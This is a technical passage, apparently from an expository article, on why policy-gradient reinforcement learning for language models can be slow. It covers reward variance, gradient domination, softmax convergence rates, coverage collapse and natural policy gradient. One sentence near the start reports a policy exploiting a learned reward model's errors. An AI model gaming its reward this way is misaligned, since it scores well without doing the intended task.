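Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward directly. This advantage faded with longer training because the policy began to exploit the learned reward's errors.

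After one epoch, the correlation between initial reward variance and the gain in the reward used for training was 0.98. The correlation with the gain in true reward, 0.83, is better evidence, because a training reward that barely separates the policy's responses also leaves little room for a measured gain in that reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true reward, while an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. All these figures come from six reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

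A second set of experiments used public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train Pythia and Llama policies of up to 3 billion. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Higher variance makes the policy change faster, but the change may not be an improvement if the reward model is inaccurate.

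Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply their variance by 100, but it would also amplify the noise in the sampled gradient. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change the trends.

### Rewards at the end of a long chain

Plateaus can be far flatter when success requires many correct decisions in a row. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each. The only reward is at the far end. One action moves the agent towards it, and the chance of reaching it under a poor policy shrinks exponentially with H. A discount factor of H/(H + 1) slightly reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, which caps the total value at H + 1.

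If the policy chooses the useful action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the norm of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). The same bound holds for all higher derivatives up to order roughly H/(40 log 2H). For H = 1,000, the first and second derivatives both have norms below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimum.

The flatness in this example comes from multiplying probabilities, not from softmax, because the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Softmax would shrink the gradient further by adding another factor of the action's probability. A language model that must produce 100 particular tokens in a row, and gives each a probability of 1/4, will produce the whole response with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

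The higher derivatives vanish too, so methods that use curvature to escape saddle points don't help. But some older methods deliberately visit unfamiliar states and solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. Starting some episodes partway along the chain also helps, because the agent then reaches the reward often enough to learn the last steps first.

In 2023, Razin and colleagues considered this kind of vanishing gradient less relevant to language models, because they treated a whole response as one action and their rewards were not sparse. Pass-or-fail rewards for long mathematical solutions are sparse, so they resemble the chain much more closely. Pretraining provides a usable gradient where there would otherwise be none, by raising the probability of each necessary token before reinforcement learning begins.

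### Why slowness is easier to prove than speed

Theorem 1 applies to real neural architectures because it needs only upper bounds. In any network, the gradient can't exceed the average size of the advantage times the largest possible effect of the weights on the log-probabilities. A proof that training is fast needs a lower bound, to guarantee that the gradient stays large all the way to the optimum. This guarantee may not hold in a neural network, because the effects of different prompts and responses on the same weights can cancel, and the logits can stop responding to the weights.

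The gradient can be zero even when the reward variance is high. In the earlier example with two weights and a logit difference of w₁w₂, setting both weights to zero gives a success rate of one half. The reward variance is then 1/4, the highest possible for a right-or-wrong reward, and the gradient is exactly zero.

*MMR1* (2025), which uses reward variance to select training prompts, gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update. The bound is proportional to the prompt's reward variance, but the constant of proportionality depends on the model and would have to be zero in the two-weight example. Choosing prompts with high variance is a sensible heuristic, since prompts with almost none are sure to contribute little, but it does not guarantee progress.

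The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues shows the same asymmetry. Its lower bound on training time holds for any autoregressive softmax policy. To prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with an inaccurate one, they also need an upper bound on the faster run's training time, which they prove only for tabular policies.

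## Proving convergence without concavity

The classical proof for concave functions relies on the gradient being large at any point far below the maximum. Expected reward J is not concave, but a weaker version of this property still holds for simple policies. This weaker property and smoothness are together enough to prove that gradient ascent reaches the best policy.

### Gradient domination

Write δ for the gap between the highest value of a function f and its current value. A gradient domination condition, also called a Łojasiewicz inequality, guarantees a minimum gradient for each size of gap. It usually takes one of two forms,

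‖∇f‖ ≥ μ√δ (strong) or ‖∇f‖ ≥ μδ (weak),

with a constant μ > 0. *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (2024) uses the name "strong" because strong convexity, the property of curving at least as much as some parabola, implies that form.

The descent lemma from the first section holds without concavity, so a step with learning rate 1/L raises an L-smooth f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Under the strong condition, each step reduces the gap δ by at least a fraction μ²/(2L), so the gap shrinks geometrically. Under the weak condition, each step reduces the gap by at least μ²δ²/(2L), so after t steps it is at most 2L/(μ²t).

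Boris Polyak proved the geometric rate in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that his condition is weaker than the main alternatives proposed over the previous 25 years. The condition does not imply convexity, as the retrospective *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) points out. For example, the function −x² − 3 sin²x is not concave, because it curves upwards around x = π/2, but its only stationary point is the maximum at zero, and it satisfies the strong condition.

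### Policies parameterised by probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues start with policies whose parameters are the probabilities of each action in each state. In text generation, these are the probabilities of each next token after each prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far). J is non-concave even in these parameters, as the earlier two-token example showed.

The proof needs advantages for single tokens. Let V(s) be the expected reward when the current policy π continues from prefix s. The advantage A(s, a) of a token a is the change in V that results from appending it. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, uses these advantages to compare π with any other policy π′. For text with a single reward at the end, it states that

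J(π′) − J(π) = Σ d′(s) Σ π′(a | s) A(s, a),

where the sums run over prefixes s and tokens a, and d′(s) is the probability that a response from π′ passes through s.

Along one response, V starts at J(π) and ends at the reward of the finished response. The difference is the sum of the changes in V at each token, and each change is that token's advantage. Averaging over responses from π′ gives the lemma.

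The task from the earlier section gives a reward of 1 only if the model picks the right token twice in a row. If π picks it with probability 1/4 each time, V is 1/16 at the start, 1/4 after one right token and 1 after two. The advantages of the right tokens are therefore 3/16 and 3/4, which add up to 15/16, the gap in expected reward between π and a perfect policy.

If π′ is an optimal policy, the lemma expresses the whole gap J* − J in terms of advantages, but it weights them by d*(s), how often the optimal policy visits each prefix. The gradient of J weights them by d(s), how often the current policy does. Let M be the largest value of d*(s)/d(s) over all prefixes. Replacing d*(s) by M·d(s), and the optimal policy's tokens by those with the highest advantage, can only increase the sum, so

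J* − J ≤ M · Σ d(s) maxₐ A(s, a).

The sum on the right is the slope of J in the direction of the most promising alternative policy. If J does not rise steeply in any direction and M is not too large, the policy is nearly optimal. This result is the gradient domination lemma of Agarwal and colleagues without the discounting. They call M the distribution mismatch coefficient.

In the two-token task, the optimal policy always reaches the prefix with one right token, and the current policy reaches it a quarter of the time, so M = 4. The slope is 3/16 + (1/4)(3/4) = 0.375, so the lemma bounds the gap by 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. The true gap is 0.94. With 100 tokens, M is 4⁹⁹, about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The inequality still holds, but a tiny slope no longer rules out a large gap, so the lemma is consistent with the flat chain of states in the previous section.

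Agarwal and colleagues reduce M by letting training episodes start from different states than the ones where performance is measured. If training also starts from prefixes along the optimal path, the current policy no longer has to find them by chance, and the guarantee still covers responses written from the beginning. But choosing these prefixes requires some knowledge of the optimal policy. A developer who has a worked solution to a mathematics problem could start episodes partway through it, which isn't possible when no solution is known.

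The analysed algorithm is projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. It finds an ε-optimal policy within a number of steps proportional to the number of states, the number of actions, M² and 1/ε². The guarantee covers the best policy found during the run, not necessarily the last one. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reports that later work improved 1/ε² to 1/ε.

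Treating a whole response as one action removes the mismatch problem. The prompts are then the only states, and they don't depend on the policy, so M = 1 if training and evaluation use the same prompts. Because J is linear in the response probabilities, the slope towards the best policy equals the gap. But there are far too many of these probabilities to adjust directly, so a useful proof has to account for softmax.

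### Convergence in the limit for softmax

The lemma does not hold for logits, because the derivative π(y)A(y) is also tiny when a response is improbable but has a large advantage. The gradient in the logits can therefore be nearly zero while the slope in the probabilities is large.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the optimum. Their proof covers Markov decision processes in general, but a shorter argument is enough for a single prompt with finitely many responses. This argument also rules out the possibility, raised in an earlier section, that the logits drift to infinity while the policy settles on an inferior response.

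Mei and colleagues show that for rewards between 0 and 1, J is smooth with constant L = 5/2, however many responses there are. With learning rate 2/5, each step raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. J can't exceed 1, so it converges to some limit and the gradient tends to zero. The gradient's components are the products π(y)A(y), so the probability of any response whose reward differs from the limit also tends to zero. The limit must therefore equal the reward of some response.

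Suppose this response is not the best one, which we call y*. J stays below the limit, so y* always has a positive advantage and its logit rises at every step. The worse responses, those with rewards below the limit, eventually have negative advantages, and from then on their logits fall. Two cases remain.

- The logit of y* grows without bound. Then y* eventually becomes far more probable than all the worse responses combined. This pushes J above its limit, which is impossible because J only rises.
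- The logit of y* stays bounded. Each step raises it by at least a fixed multiple of π(y*), so the values of π(y*) over all steps have a finite sum. The probabilities of the worse responses are at most a constant multiple of π(y*), so they have a finite sum as well. The supposed winner has a positive advantage only because worse responses pull the average down, so its total gain in logit is also finite. But then it can't become infinitely more probable than y*, and y* keeps some probability, which contradicts the requirement that it lose all of it.

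Both cases are impossible, so the reward converges to its maximum. The argument doesn't show how many steps this takes, but Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the number grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

### A convergence rate

Mei and colleagues obtained the first rate for this algorithm by proving a gradient domination inequality for softmax. The length of a vector is at least the size of any of its entries. The entry of ∇J for the best response is its probability times its advantage, and its advantage is exactly the gap δ = J* − J. Hence

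‖∇J‖ ≥ π(y*) · δ.

This inequality has the weak form, with π(y*) in place of the constant μ. It is called non-uniform because π(y*) changes with the policy. If several responses share the highest reward, the factor is instead their total probability divided by the square root of their number.

Let c be the lowest probability that the best response has at any step of training. Each step then shrinks the gap by at least c²δ²/5. Dividing by the gaps before and after the step shows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step. The gap is at most 1 at the start, so

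δ ≤ 5/(c²t) at step t.

(The theorem omits the 5, but the lemma it follows from includes it.) If the best response's probability never falls below 0.1, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes at most 50,000 steps. If that probability falls to 0.001, the bound rises to 500 million steps.

The bound is useful only if c is greater than zero. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the probability of the best response tends to 1, so it stays above one half from some step onwards. Only finitely many steps come before that, and softmax never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so the lowest value is positive and c cannot be zero.

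This reasoning shows that c exists but doesn't give its value. According to Cen and Chi, c depends on the path that training takes, not only on where it starts. It can be extremely small. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs decision problems that require an exponential number of steps even with exact gradients. The next section explains how the best response can lose probability during training.

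For some starting points c is known. Mei and colleagues prove that once the best response's logit receives the largest increase of all, this continues at every later step and its probability never falls again. The condition holds whenever no other response is more probable than the best one. It therefore holds for a uniform policy over K responses, where c = 1/K and the bound becomes

δ ≤ 5K²/t.

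### Limits on any better bound

Mei and colleagues show that the inequality cannot be sharpened by dropping the factor π(y*). Their example has three responses with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2, where ε is a small number. The gap is 1 − 2ε, close to its maximum, but the gradient has a length of at most 3ε. With ε = 0.001, the gap is 0.998 and the gradient has a length of 0.0024. Any valid factor must then be below 0.0025, and π(y*) is already close to that limit at 0.002.

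Subtracting 4 from each reward leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0 without changing the gap or the gradient. The example is therefore equivalent to an ordinary task with one correct response and two wrong ones, in which the model rarely produces the correct one.

The dependence on t can't improve either. Write Δ for the difference between the highest reward and the second highest. Mei and colleagues prove a reversed inequality,

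‖∇J‖ ≤ (√2/Δ) · δ,

so the gradient fades at least in proportion to the gap as the policy approaches the optimum. From this they derive that for any learning rate up to 1, the gap is at least Δ²/(6t) once t is large enough. Plain gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy can't converge geometrically, even with exact gradients, and each halving of the remaining gap takes about as many steps as all the training before it. Other update rules and regularised objectives have faster rates, which a later section covers.

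The two bounds leave a wide range for the constant. With one correct and one incorrect response, a uniform start and learning rate 2/5, they place the gap between 0.17/t and 20/t for large t. The previous section's equation for this example gives about 1.25/t. The upper bound is therefore 16 times too high when K is 2, and it gets looser as K grows.

### The bound at the scale of a language model

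Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes responses of exactly 10 tokens. The number of possible responses, K, is then 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷. From a uniform start, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 5K²/0.01 steps, which is about 5 × 10⁹⁶. Many current vocabularies are larger. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examines three open models whose vocabularies have between 130,000 and 248,000 entries. With the largest of these, K is about 10⁵⁴ and the bound is about 4 × 10¹¹⁰ steps.

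The bound is loose, but the actual convergence time can also be impossibly long. If exactly one response is correct, gradient flow from a uniform start takes time of about K to reach a success rate of one half. At learning rate 2/5, this is roughly 2 × 10⁴⁷ steps for the smaller vocabulary, which is still far below the bound.

The theorem's bound remains loose even when many responses are correct. If one response in a hundred were correct, the model would succeed 1% of the time from the start, and a real training run could make quick progress. The theorem would still give a bound of 500K/t, because a tabular policy has to raise the logit of each correct response separately, and the objective's derivative with respect to each of those logits is about 1/K.

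Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained policy rather than a uniform one, so sensible responses are already vastly more probable than random strings. The bound is then 5/(c²t), with an unknown c in place of 1/K. If the best response started with a probability of 0.01 and never fell below it, the theorem would guarantee a gap of 0.01 after 5 million steps. That is still far too many, but a good starting policy greatly reduces the number. The guarantee that the best response never loses probability covers policies where it is already the most probable one. A pretrained model may well give a different response the highest probability, so the best response's initial probability is only an upper limit on c.

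### Counting tokens instead of responses

Treating each token as an action makes c look much better. A uniform policy gives the best next token a probability of 1/50,000, not 10⁻⁴⁷. Mei and colleagues extend their theorem to Markov decision processes with discounting, where c is the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to the best action in any state. Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023), in *Beyond Stationarity*, prove a version without discounting for episodes of fixed length H, which is closer to text generation. For rewards of at most 1 per step, it guarantees a gap of ε after

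10 · H⁵ · S · M² / (c²ε) steps,

where S is the number of states and M is the mismatch coefficient relative to the distribution of starting states.

The number of states makes the step count exponential in response length again. Responses of 10 tokens pass through about 2 × 10⁴² possible prefixes, and a tabular policy has separate logits for each. Even if M has its ideal value of 1 and c never drops below 1/50,000, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁵⁹ steps for a gap of 0.01. The paper also acknowledges that it lacks a proof that c is independent of H, so longer responses may make c smaller.

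Klein and colleagues reduce the factor H⁵ to H³ by training the policy for the last step first, then the one before it, and so on. Under ordinary training, the advantage of an early token depends on how well the model completes the response, so early updates can point in a poor direction while the later steps are still untrained. Training backwards makes the factor 100 times smaller in the example but doesn't change the number of prefixes.

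### What the theorems assume

These rates require the exact gradient, an average over all 10⁴⁷ responses in the example. Two later papers remove this requirement for a tabular softmax policy with a single state. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that with sampled rewards and a constant learning rate, the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/t in the long run. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to the optimum with probability one for any constant learning rate, however large. Neither result resolves the difficulty of having exponentially many responses.

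The softmax theorems also assume that every response, or every token after every prefix, has its own free logit. This assumption makes the derivative for the best response exactly π(y*)δ. Responses share weights in a neural network, so the lower bound on the gradient can fail, as it does in the earlier two-weight example.

Finally, training must have a positive probability of starting from each state. Mei and colleagues show how convergence can fail without this condition, using a set of separate one-step problems, one of which never appears in training. The gradient for its logits is always zero, so the policy on that problem never changes, however bad it is. In a language model with a tabular policy, every prompt outside the training set would be such a problem. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether the condition is necessary in general, and this example shows that it is necessary when the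 states are disconnected. Mei and colleagues left the question open for problems in which every policy eventually settles into a single connected set of states.

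## How training can lose the best response on the way

A pretrained model may give the best response a reasonable probability, yet training may still take a very long time to make that response the most likely one. The cause is usually a mediocre response, one whose reward is above the policy's current average but below the maximum. As poor responses lose probability, the mediocre response gains most of what they lose, and the best response can become less likely even though expected reward J rises at every step. The constant c in the previous section's convergence bound is the lowest probability the best response has during training, so it can be far smaller than the starting probability.

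### A detour of 7,000 steps

Mei and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They train a tabular policy with exact gradients and a learning rate of 2/5 from two similar starting points. Both give the worst response a probability of 0.94. The favourable start gives the best response 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, and the unfavourable start swaps these two probabilities. The expected rewards are almost the same, 0.153 and 0.149.

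From the favourable start, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. From the unfavourable start, it moves towards the second-best response and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

The derivative of J with respect to a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. At the unfavourable start, the best response has the larger advantage (0.851 versus 0.751), but the second-best response is five times as probable, so its logit rises 4.4 times as fast. At the favourable start, the best response has both the larger advantage and the larger probability, so its logit rises fastest throughout.

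A response's probability can fall even while its logit rises, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. A response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. At first the worst response dominates this average and its logit is falling, so both better responses gain. From the unfavourable start, the best response's probability climbs from 0.01 to about 0.03. By then the second-best response is common, and its rising logit dominates the average. The best response's probability then drops to about 0.004, while J approaches 0.9. At that point each step raises the best response's logit by only about 0.00015.

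The detour ends because the second-best response gets its advantage from the worst one. In this example its advantage equals 0.8 times the probability of the worst response minus 0.1 times the probability of the best. As the worst response disappears, so does the advantage. For any three responses with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, Mei and colleagues prove that the best response reaches its lowest probability no later than the first step at which it is

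(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

times as probable as the worst. Here the ratio is 4. If the second-best reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the ratio would be 44.5, so the best response could go on losing probability for much longer.

### Delays that multiply across decisions

In a problem with several steps, an action can look mediocre only because the policy handles the later steps badly. A model that can't finish a proof gains little reward from starting it correctly, so a safer opening that earns a small reward may have a larger advantage. The correct opening then loses probability while the model is still learning how to continue from it. Once the model can continue from it, training has to raise the opening's probability from a much lower level.

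Li and colleagues prove that such delays can compound. They construct Markov decision processes with only three actions per state, in which the best action in one state depends on the policy having learned to act well in others. Training uses exact gradients, starts from a uniform policy and begins episodes in every state with equal probability. The number of steps it needs is nevertheless at least of the order of

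(1/α) · S^(2^(c′/(1 − γ))),

where α is the learning rate, S is the number of states, c′ is a positive constant and γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the value of an action.

The exponent is itself exponential because the delay in one state is at least the delay in a state that training must solve earlier, raised to a power greater than one. For example, if the first delay lasts 100 steps and each later delay is the previous one raised to the power 1.5, the next three delays last 1,000, about 32,000 and about 5.6 million steps.

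In the chain of states from an earlier section, the gradient vanished because a poor policy almost never reached the reward. Here training begins in every state, so the policy doesn't have to find the important ones by chance, and the initial policy is uniform, so every best action starts with a probability of one third. Training is slow because of how the updates then change those probabilities.

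### How long a mediocre response can delay training

Even a single decision can produce an arbitrarily long delay. Earlier work showed that a policy that gives a mediocre response almost every time takes a long time to move away from it. Shang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent can lead a policy into that position.

Their Theorem 1 concerns one prompt and a policy whose responses have orthonormal feature vectors, which makes it behave like a tabular policy. There is one best response, one mediocre response and a set of bad ones. The theorem compares two training runs under gradient flow with exact gradients. One run uses the true reward, and the other uses a reward altered only so that the mediocre response gets the lowest value. The target for both runs is the same true expected reward, which is higher than the mediocre response's reward.

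Let p₀ be the initial probability of the best response. Training time is at least a constant times p₀^(−14/13) with the true reward, and at most a constant times p₀^(−1) with the altered reward. The difference grows without limit as p₀ shrinks, so training can reach the correct behaviour faster with the altered reward than with the true one.

The proof tracks how each response's logit changes during training. Under the true reward, the mediocre response is so much more probable than the best one that its logit rises much faster, despite its smaller advantage. The best response's probability therefore falls at least until the mediocre response's probability is within a constant times p₀^(14/13) of 1. The gradient is then tiny, and a bound on how fast the policy can leave this region gives the minimum time. Under the altered reward, the mediocre response has a negative advantage from the start.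 Only the best response's logit rises, so its probability increases throughout.

The theorem applies only to a policy that already gives a mediocre answer most of the time. Its conditions require the bad responses to have a total initial probability of at most 0.1 and the best response to have one below 0.014, so the mediocre response starts with a probability of at least 0.88. The ratio between the proved bounds on the two training times also grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 2.9 when p₀ becomes a million times smaller.

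The true delay is probably much longer than the bound. The derivatives of J with respect to the logits sum to zero, because the average advantage under the policy is zero. While the best response is very rare, its own logit hardly moves, so if there is a single bad response, its logit must fall as fast as the mediocre logit rises. The odds of the best response against the bad one therefore grow only as the square root of the odds of the mediocre response against the bad one. Recovery begins when the best response's probability reaches some fixed multiple of the bad one's, and by then it has dropped to a level roughly proportional to p₀². By this estimate, making p₀ ten times smaller makes training take about a hundred times longer.

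Simulations by Shang and colleagues show the same pattern. The best response has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these rewards, the policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stagnates. If the mediocre response's reward is −1 instead, the policy moves directly to the best response. Training takes longer in the first case, and the gap widens as the best response's initial probability falls. The trend is similar with sampled gradients.

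The true reward has a higher initial variance than the altered reward, so the low initial variance that explained the flat regions in an earlier section does not explain this result. The true reward's variance collapses only during training, when the model comes to produce the mediocre response nearly every time. Someone who measured reward variance before training would have expected the true reward to work faster. Responses that share features can lengthen or shorten the delay, as a later section explains.

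### Partial credit for a language model

The same paper contains an experiment on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and added two constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of writing constraints that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts within a dataset had the same two constraints.

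The experiment used GRPO to train the model under two reward schemes. The partial-credit scheme gave a response 0.5 for each of the two constraints it satisfied. The all-or-nothing scheme gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Under partial credit, a response that satisfies only the easier constraint is mediocre in the theorem's sense.

When the model initially satisfied one constraint noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. When the two initial success rates were similar, both schemes tended to work well.

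Once the model satisfies the easier constraint every time, partial credit gives rewards of 0.5 or 1, and the all-or-nothing scheme gives 0 or 1. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so both schemes then produce the same updates. If one run remains stuck and the other doesn't, the difference must come from earlier in training. By then, responses that satisfy the harder constraint had probably become too rare to appear in the stuck model's samples.

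But partial credit isn't always harmful. Shang and colleagues also found pairs of constraints with very unequal initial success rates that the model learned quickly under partial credit, including cases where all-or-nothing reward failed. One possible reason is that a network may not treat whole responses as separate competing units. If one set of weights controlled the first constraint and another set the second, partial credit would add two independent objectives, and progress on one would not reduce the other. Partial credit is also useful when the model almost never satisfies both constraints, because the all-or-nothing reward is then zero for nearly every sample. The paper cites earlier work in which partial credit followed by all-or-nothing reward did better than all-or-nothing reward from the start.

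### Coverage collapse from a good starting model

In the examples so far, the best response was rare at the start, except in the multi-step problems. Huang and colleagues show that training on a single decision can be extremely slow even when the starting model produces the best response one time in six.

They measure a policy by its coverage, meaning how readily it produces optimal responses. The coverage number C is the average over prompts of

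1 / (probability that the policy gives an optimal response).

For a given prompt, C is the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response, so smaller is better. Coverage collapse occurs when training makes optimal responses less likely, and so raises C, while expected reward still increases.

Their Theorem 2.1 uses one prompt and a tabular policy. For a target gap ε of at most 1/64, the responses are as follows.

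| Response | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Near-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε worthless responses | 0 each | 1/2 in total |

The initial coverage number is 6. Drawing 26 responses from this model and keeping the one with the highest reward yields the best response more than 99% of the time, without any training.

REINFORCE with exact gradients and a learning rate α of up to 1/5 takes far longer when ε is small. Before the policy can reach a gap of ε and stay there, its coverage number must first grow to between one seventh of e^(1/(4√ε)) and three times that value. Expected reward rises at every step of this collapse. The number of training steps is at least

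e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε).

### Why many worthless responses make it worse

The sum of all logits stays constant, so as the near-best response's logit rises, the worthless responses' logits fall, and the more of them there are, the less each one falls. With 100 equally bad responses, each one's logit falls only a hundredth as fast as the near-best logit rises. The best response's logit hardly moves once that response is rare, so it gains almost nothing on the worthless responses' logits and falls behind the near-best logit almost as fast as they do.

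Suppose the near-best response's odds against each worthless response grow by a factor of a million. With one worthless response, the best response's odds against it grow by a factor of about 1,000, by the square-root rule above. With 100 worthless responses, the square root becomes a 101st root, and the best response's odds against each of them grow by a factor of only about 1.15. The best response's odds against the near-best one then fall by a factor of about 870,000.

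The proof of Theorem 2.1 tracks the same ratios. During the collapse, the best response's probability stays between one third and about four times the combined probability of all the worthless responses. That combined probability shrinks exponentially relative to the probability of the near-best response, so the best response's probability must shrink too.

The small difference between the two highest rewards delays the recovery. The near-best response has a positive advantage until the best response is (1 − 3ε)/(3ε) times as probable as all the worthless ones combined. With ε = 0.001, this threshold is about 332, while the ratio starts at one third. To reach the target, the policy must also reduce the near-best response's probability to a third or less, since its reward is 3ε below the best. But the best response is now extremely rare, so its logit grows at a rate of only about 3ε times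 its probability.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Theorem 2.1 holds even with a KL penalty to the starting model, for every value of the coefficient β, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also prevents the policy from reaching the target.

The best policy under the penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The near-best response starts twice as probable as the best one and must end up no more than half as probable. This requires exp(3ε/β) to be at least 4, so β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε.

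A penalty this weak does little to stop the best response from disappearing. With ε = 0.001, β is at most 0.0022. If the best response has become 1,000 times less probable than under the starting model, the penalty adds no more than 0.015 to its effective reward. The gradient multiplies this bonus by the response's probability, which is also tiny.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence, which averages over responses from the current policy. A response that the policy has stopped producing therefore contributes almost nothing. A policy that never gave the best response but otherwise matched the starting model would have a divergence of only log(6/5), or 0.18. With β = 0.0022, the penalty would be 0.0004. Replacing the reference policy during training allows a much stronger penalty, as the next section explains.

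The published constants give the following minimum numbers of steps at a learning rate of 1/5.

| Target gap ε | Any KL penalty to the starting model | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

The theorem's lower bound on training time is almost trivial at a gap of one percentage point and becomes large only at much smaller gaps. Both columns list lower bounds, and the true times may be longer, so comparing them doesn't prove that a penalty speeds up training.

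Huang and colleagues changed the instance for their own simulation to make the collapse easier to see. They used 100 worthless responses and lowered the near-best reward to 0.8 and the best response's initial probability to 1/16. With exact gradients, a KL penalty and a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE first reached an expected reward of 0.99 at step 7,364. Sampling 72 responses from the starting model would find the best one with a probability above 99%.

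### Constructed examples and real training runs

All the theorems in this section use rewards and starting probabilities chosen to produce a delay. They prove that the starting model's coverage alone can't guarantee fast training, but they don't show how often these conditions occur in real training.

With right-or-wrong rewards, J on a single prompt is the probability of an optimal response, so coverage on that prompt can't get worse while J rises. A tabular policy has separate logits for each prompt, so exact gradient ascent with a small enough learning rate and no KL penalty improves coverage on every prompt that is not already solved. A collapse under right-or-wrong rewards therefore needs a cause that these theorems leave out, such as noisy gradients or prompts that compete for the same weights. The attraction to mediocre responses is more relevant to learned reward models, which give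 graded scores, and to programs that award partial credit.

The harm from getting stuck also varies. In the instance of Theorem 2.1, the near-best response has a reward only 3ε below the maximum. With ε = 0.001, a policy stuck there loses 0.003, and a developer might reasonably not care. The training time is exponential because the theorem requires the policy to get within ε of the maximum. Getting stuck is more serious in the simulations with a mediocre reward of 0.8 and in the IFBench runs, where a model that learns only the easier constraint never completes the task.

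Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in the more complex landscapes of real training because it already occurs in their very simple construction. This is plausible, but the added complexity could make collapse more or less likely. For example, shared weights can raise the probability of a rare good response along with similar common ones. They also describe DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two training recipes for reasoning models, as successful without any KL penalty. Coverage collapse therefore doesn't always prevent useful improvement, although we can't tell from a successful run whether the model lost even better responses along the way.

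The IFBench experiment is the most direct evidence from a language model. It shows that partial credit can stop a model from learning something it learns from the same starting point under a different reward. But the experiment used sampled gradients, so we can't tell whether the failure came from the effect in the theorems or from bad luck in sampling. A rare response that doesn't appear in a batch gets no direct reinforcement, and updates that favour other responses can make it rarer still. The cases in which partial credit did no harm show that unequal starting probabilities alone don't predict a failure.

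## Natural gradients, regularisation and resets of the reference policy

The softmax gradient contains each response's probability as a factor, which causes the long plateaus and lets a common mediocre response overtake a rare better one. Natural policy gradient removes this factor by changing the update. Other methods keep the ordinary gradient and change the objective, either by adding a penalty or repeatedly replacing the reference policy.

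### Measuring a step by how much the policy changes

Ordinary gradient ascent moves in the direction that raises J fastest per unit of distance in parameter space. That distance is a poor measure of how much the policy changes. For example, adding 1 to a response's logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.000001 to only 0.0000027.

Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by KL divergence instead. If the parameters change by a small vector v, the divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ vᵀFv, where

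F = E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)ᵀ ]

is the Fisher information matrix. The update is θ ← θ + αF⁺∇J, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. It inverts F along the directions that change the policy and leaves out those that don't. The result is the direction that raises J most for a given small change in the policy. A matrix that multiplies the gradient in this way is a preconditioner.

For a tabular policy and one prompt, the preconditioner has a simple effect. If F multiplies the vector of advantages, the entry for response y is

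π(y)A(y) − π(y) Σ π(y′)A(y′).

The sum is the average advantage, which is zero, so F turns the advantages into the ordinary gradient π(y)A(y). The pseudoinverse undoes this and returns the advantages, apart from a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the policy. Each logit therefore moves by αA(y), and the new policy is

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(αA(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is the multiplicative weights update, a classical algorithm for online learning.

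Under natural policy gradient, the probability of the best response never falls, because that response has the largest advantage. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, plain gradient ascent needed more than 7,000 steps from the unfavourable start. From the same start and with the same learning rate, natural policy gradient comes within 0.01 of the maximum after 96 steps. Each step multiplies the odds of the best response against the second-best by exp(0.04), however rare the two responses are.

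### A bound without the number of states or actions

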